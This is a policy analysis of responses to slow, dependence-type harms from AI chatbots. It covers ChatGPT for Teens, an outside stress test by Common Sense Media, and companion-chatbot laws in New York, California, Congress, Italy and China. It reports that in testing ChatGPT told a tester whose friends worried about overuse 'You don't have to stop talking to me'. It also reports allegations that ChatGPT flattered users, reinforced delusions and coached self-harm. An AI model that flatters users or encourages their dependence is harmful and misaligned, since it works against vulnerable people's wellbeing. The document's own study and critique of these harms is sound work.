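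OpenAI also tested long conversations in which users asked for self-harm instructions, and estimated that its latest models were still more than 95% reliable. These tests address the weakening of safeguards that the company had acknowledged in August, but they don't show how months of acceptable replies affect a user.

The most lasting change may be that OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models. But a lower score doesn't necessarily stop a release. In August 2026, OpenAI released an update whose self-harm score had fallen significantly.

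### Taking a chatbot away

OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying customers after protests, and removed it on February 13, 2026. The final removal distressed some users, which shows that they were attached to the model but not whether they were better off with it. If OpenAI had surveyed them before the removal and three months later, it could have learned whether they saw more of their friends or just moved to another chatbot.

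In November 2025, Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18. This is the most direct response to harm that emerges slowly, because teenagers can't become more dependent on a character they can no longer talk to. But adults can still use the chats, and teenagers can try to pass as adults or switch to another app.

Researchers could also use the age limit to compare users just under 18, who lost their chats, with users just over 18, who kept them. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so if the chats were doing harm, the younger group should have been doing better after a few months, once any initial distress had passed. The comparison would work only if the company's age checks were reasonably accurate.

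### Parental controls and ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. LiFO's Greek-language article *ChatGPT* describes a father who got around them in five minutes by logging out and opening a new account on the same computer. An alert about a risky conversation took 24 hours to reach him. The controls also needed the teenager's consent, so they worked best in families where parent and child already trusted each other.

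In December 2025, OpenAI told its models to avoid romantic, sexual or violent role-play with teenagers, even when a user presents it as fiction, according to Fox News' *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*. Attorneys general from 42 states had recently urged technology companies to protect children better.

OpenAI combined these measures in ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says the company automatically moves people into this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. Teenagers get more frequent break reminders, and parents can set "Quiet Hours" and receive alerts in limited high-risk situations, according to Aryan's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for teens with added safety, parental controls*.

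Break reminders and Quiet Hours can shorten an evening's use, but they don't show whether use is growing. A monthly message showing that a girl had spent 90 hours on ChatGPT, up from 10 the month before, would do more to reveal an increase. Alerts are sent in response to a crisis, so a boy who slowly stops seeing his friends might never trigger one.

### An outside test of the teen version

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT before and after the August launch and rated the teen version an "unacceptable risk". Its researchers sent about 4,000 prompts from fake teenage accounts, according to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026). Of 390 prompts about mental health, three child psychiatrists judged that 201 called for a crisis response. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* gives the results for those 201:

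| What the reply contained | Before ChatGPT for Teens | ChatGPT for Teens |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline number | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

If each prompt is counted once, the drop in replies that gave a hotline number is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear whether the newer replies are worse, since a trusted adult may help a teenager more than a phone number would. In KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), Tom Siegel, who led the testing, said that answers in a crisis had become shorter and better in substance. The block on role-play also worked.

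In a dedicated test with a dozen linked accounts, no parent received an alert. OpenAI objected that the parental controls may not yet have been active. That could explain the missing alerts, but it can't easily explain the drop in hotline numbers, which shouldn't depend on a parent's account. Age detection also failed. Testers told ChatGPT how old they were and it saved this in its memory, but it did not properly move their accounts to the teen version.

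One tester wrote that other friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much. In a reply directly relevant to dependence, ChatGPT validated the tester's feelings and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." A teenager who heard this regularly might well pay less attention to worried friends.

Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter laws, so it is not a neutral judge. But the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that did the testing, which makes a bias against OpenAI less likely. The published comparisons cover single replies and short sessions, so they can't show whether teenagers using the new version become less dependent over a school term.

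### The first companion laws

New York's first law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025. According to EIN Presswire's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*, companies must detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer the user to a crisis service, and state at the start of a session, and every three hours after that, that the companion isn't human. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and fines help pay for suicide prevention.

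Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It required a similar crisis protocol and, for users known to be minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break. It also let people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

SB 243 also required companies to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they had referred users to crisis services. Outsiders can follow this number over time, but like counts of reported incidents, it could rise simply because more people used chatbots. The number of users who needed a second referral within three months would be a better indicator of whether people were getting worse.

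The evidence for notices is weak. A woman who talks to her companion for three hours every night would see one notice as she began and perhaps another as she was finishing, and would learn nothing new from either. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that such labels do little to counter flattery, and OpenAI's figures on break reminders include no comparison.

### California and New York in 2026

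On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", named after Adam Raine. OpenAI, which his parents are suing, publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). It replaces SB 243's rules for minors. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* lists these default settings for children, which only a parent can change:

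- The chatbot keeps no persistent memory of conversations, with some exceptions from age 16.
- The app sends no push notifications.
- A child can use the chatbot for no more than one hour without a break and two hours a day.

These settings go further than notices because they act on stored memory and long hours, two of the ways in which harm might accumulate. But there is little evidence for the exact limits. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory made little difference to most outcomes. A teenager who used the full two hours every day for four weeks would spend 56 hours with the chatbot, about 23 times as long as the average participant in the trial by MIT and OpenAI. No trial has shown that this much use is safe. Still, the two-hour limit is well below the 3.7 hours a day that Adam's parents allege he reached.

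A company must also assess the risks to children before it offers a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. According to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*, the law requires annual risk assessments and independent child-safety audits, and is the first in the country to do so. These requirements are the part of the law most likely to produce evidence about slow harms. A company might try to satisfy them with the short tests it already runs, so whether they produce that evidence depends largely on what auditors accept. Auditors could, for example, ask for a four-week panel of teenagers who already use the product, or for the share of new users who show signs of dependence after three months.

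Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law on October 28, 2026. From January 1, 2027, it bars chatbots from flattering minors, claiming to have feelings, suggesting that they have a relationship with the minor or encouraging minors to keep their conversations secret. It also bars chatbots from using what a minor said about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). The law covers general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps.

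The 12-hour rule should make it harder for thirty separate chats to have the same effect as one long chat. But it could also endanger users who have disclosed suicidal thoughts. If a boy says on Monday that he wants to die and opens a new chat on Tuesday, a chatbot that can't use Monday's conversation may treat an ambiguous question as harmless. OpenAI has been trying to make its models remember such disclosures, and the rule is safe only if it allows this.

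New York has banned "unsafe" chatbot behavior with kids. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Boston 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). For example, telling a girl that her essay is good could be flattery or a fair assessment. Business groups call the law unconstitutionally vague (Atkins, *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids*, 2026).

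Both of the 2026 laws mainly protect minors, but only one of the seven people in the November 2025 lawsuits, Amaurie Lacey, was under 18. An adult in New York who develops paranoid beliefs still gets only a notice every three hours and, if the chatbot detects suicidal thoughts, a crisis referral.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

The GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18 in the United States. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on April 30, 2026. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that before the vote, senators limited the bill's age checks to companion chatbots and dropped the requirement for a notice every 30 minutes, but kept the one for a notice at the start of each conversation. They also raised the criminal fine to $250,000 per offence. The full Senate had not yet scheduled a vote. If the bill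 doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Lawmakers have also proposed alternatives to the bill. Senator Ted Cruz voted for it but has proposed family accounts that parents manage. In August, another Senate committee approved four child-safety proposals, some of which cover chatbots, after the House had already passed a package that several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

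The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has asked the questions most relevant to slow harm. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harms of their chatbots, both before and after release. *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*, a Western Journal article supporting the GUARD Act, mentions the orders. The companies' answers could reveal internal studies that no outsider has seen. But the orders cover only information the companies already have, so a company that never measured dependence can truthfully answer that it has no data.

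On October 21, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Google's chief executive and asked about the company's research on harms to children, citing concerns that pupils were coming to depend on AI for schoolwork and emotional support (Keith, 2026, *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*).

### The states' lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and coached some users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’: eight states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*).

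The states' main claims rest on consumer-protection law, which generally lets a state win penalties for misleading statements without proving that a product caused a particular death, the hardest problem in the families' cases. The states say OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, so a court may have to consider whether tests of a few messages are adequate for a product people use for months.

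Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) says the allegations may all concern events before ChatGPT for Teens, though the states doubt that the new version is safer. OpenAI points to its protections for teenagers, including break reminders, and wants rules "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

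### Italy and China

In 2025, Italy's data-protection authority fined Luka, which makes Replika, €5 million for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages. Both violations are easier to prove than dependence, and neither required the authority to decide whether Replika had harmed anyone emotionally.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. A December 2025 draft would have made companies assess how dependent users were becoming and intervene if they showed signs of addiction. Those requirements come much closer to tracking harm over time than a notice every three hours does. They would also have required companies to judge every user's emotional state, with the errors that classifiers make when searching for something rare.

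The main rules differ in how much they would reveal about change in users:

| Rule | What it mainly requires | Evidence about users over time |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Crisis referrals and notices | None |
| California, SB 243 | Crisis referrals and notices | Yearly totals of referrals |
| California, SB 1119 | Limits on memory and hours for minors, risk assessments, audits | Possible, if assessors or auditors ask for it |
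| New York, 2026 | Bans on flattery and other behaviour with minors | None |
| GUARD Act (not yet law) | Age checks and a ban for minors | None |
| China, draft of 2025 | Intervention when users seem addicted | Assessments of users' dependence |

### Privacy, speech and lost support

To keep minors out, a company has to check adults' ages too. Under the GUARD Act, people could prove their age with a government ID or with information that a bank, app store or device already holds. The Software and Information Industry Association opposed the bill, citing the risks of large-scale ID collection to privacy and free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has similar concerns, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*. People who want to talk to a chatbot about their sexuality or suicidal thoughts may decide not to if they have to show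 ID first.

Under SB 1119, companies can avoid age checks by treating every user as a child. But then a 40-year-old would also get the two-hour limit, and the company couldn't lift it unless it actually knew that she was an adult.

Restrictions can also take away something useful. Tech:NYC, an industry group, says New York's law could cut children off from tools that help them learn, as Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports. This objection is stronger for teenagers who have nobody else to confide in. The study of severely lonely students in China suggests that some young people might benefit from an AI companion, but the large trials all tested adults, so the effect of a ban on a lonely 15-year-old is largely unknown.

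In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues against age verification and blanket bans, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork of rules. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and narrow safeguards against documented harms. That is reasonable for harms that a short test can document, but slow harms may stay undocumented until someone follows users for months. For slow harms, transparency would have to come first and include data on how users change.
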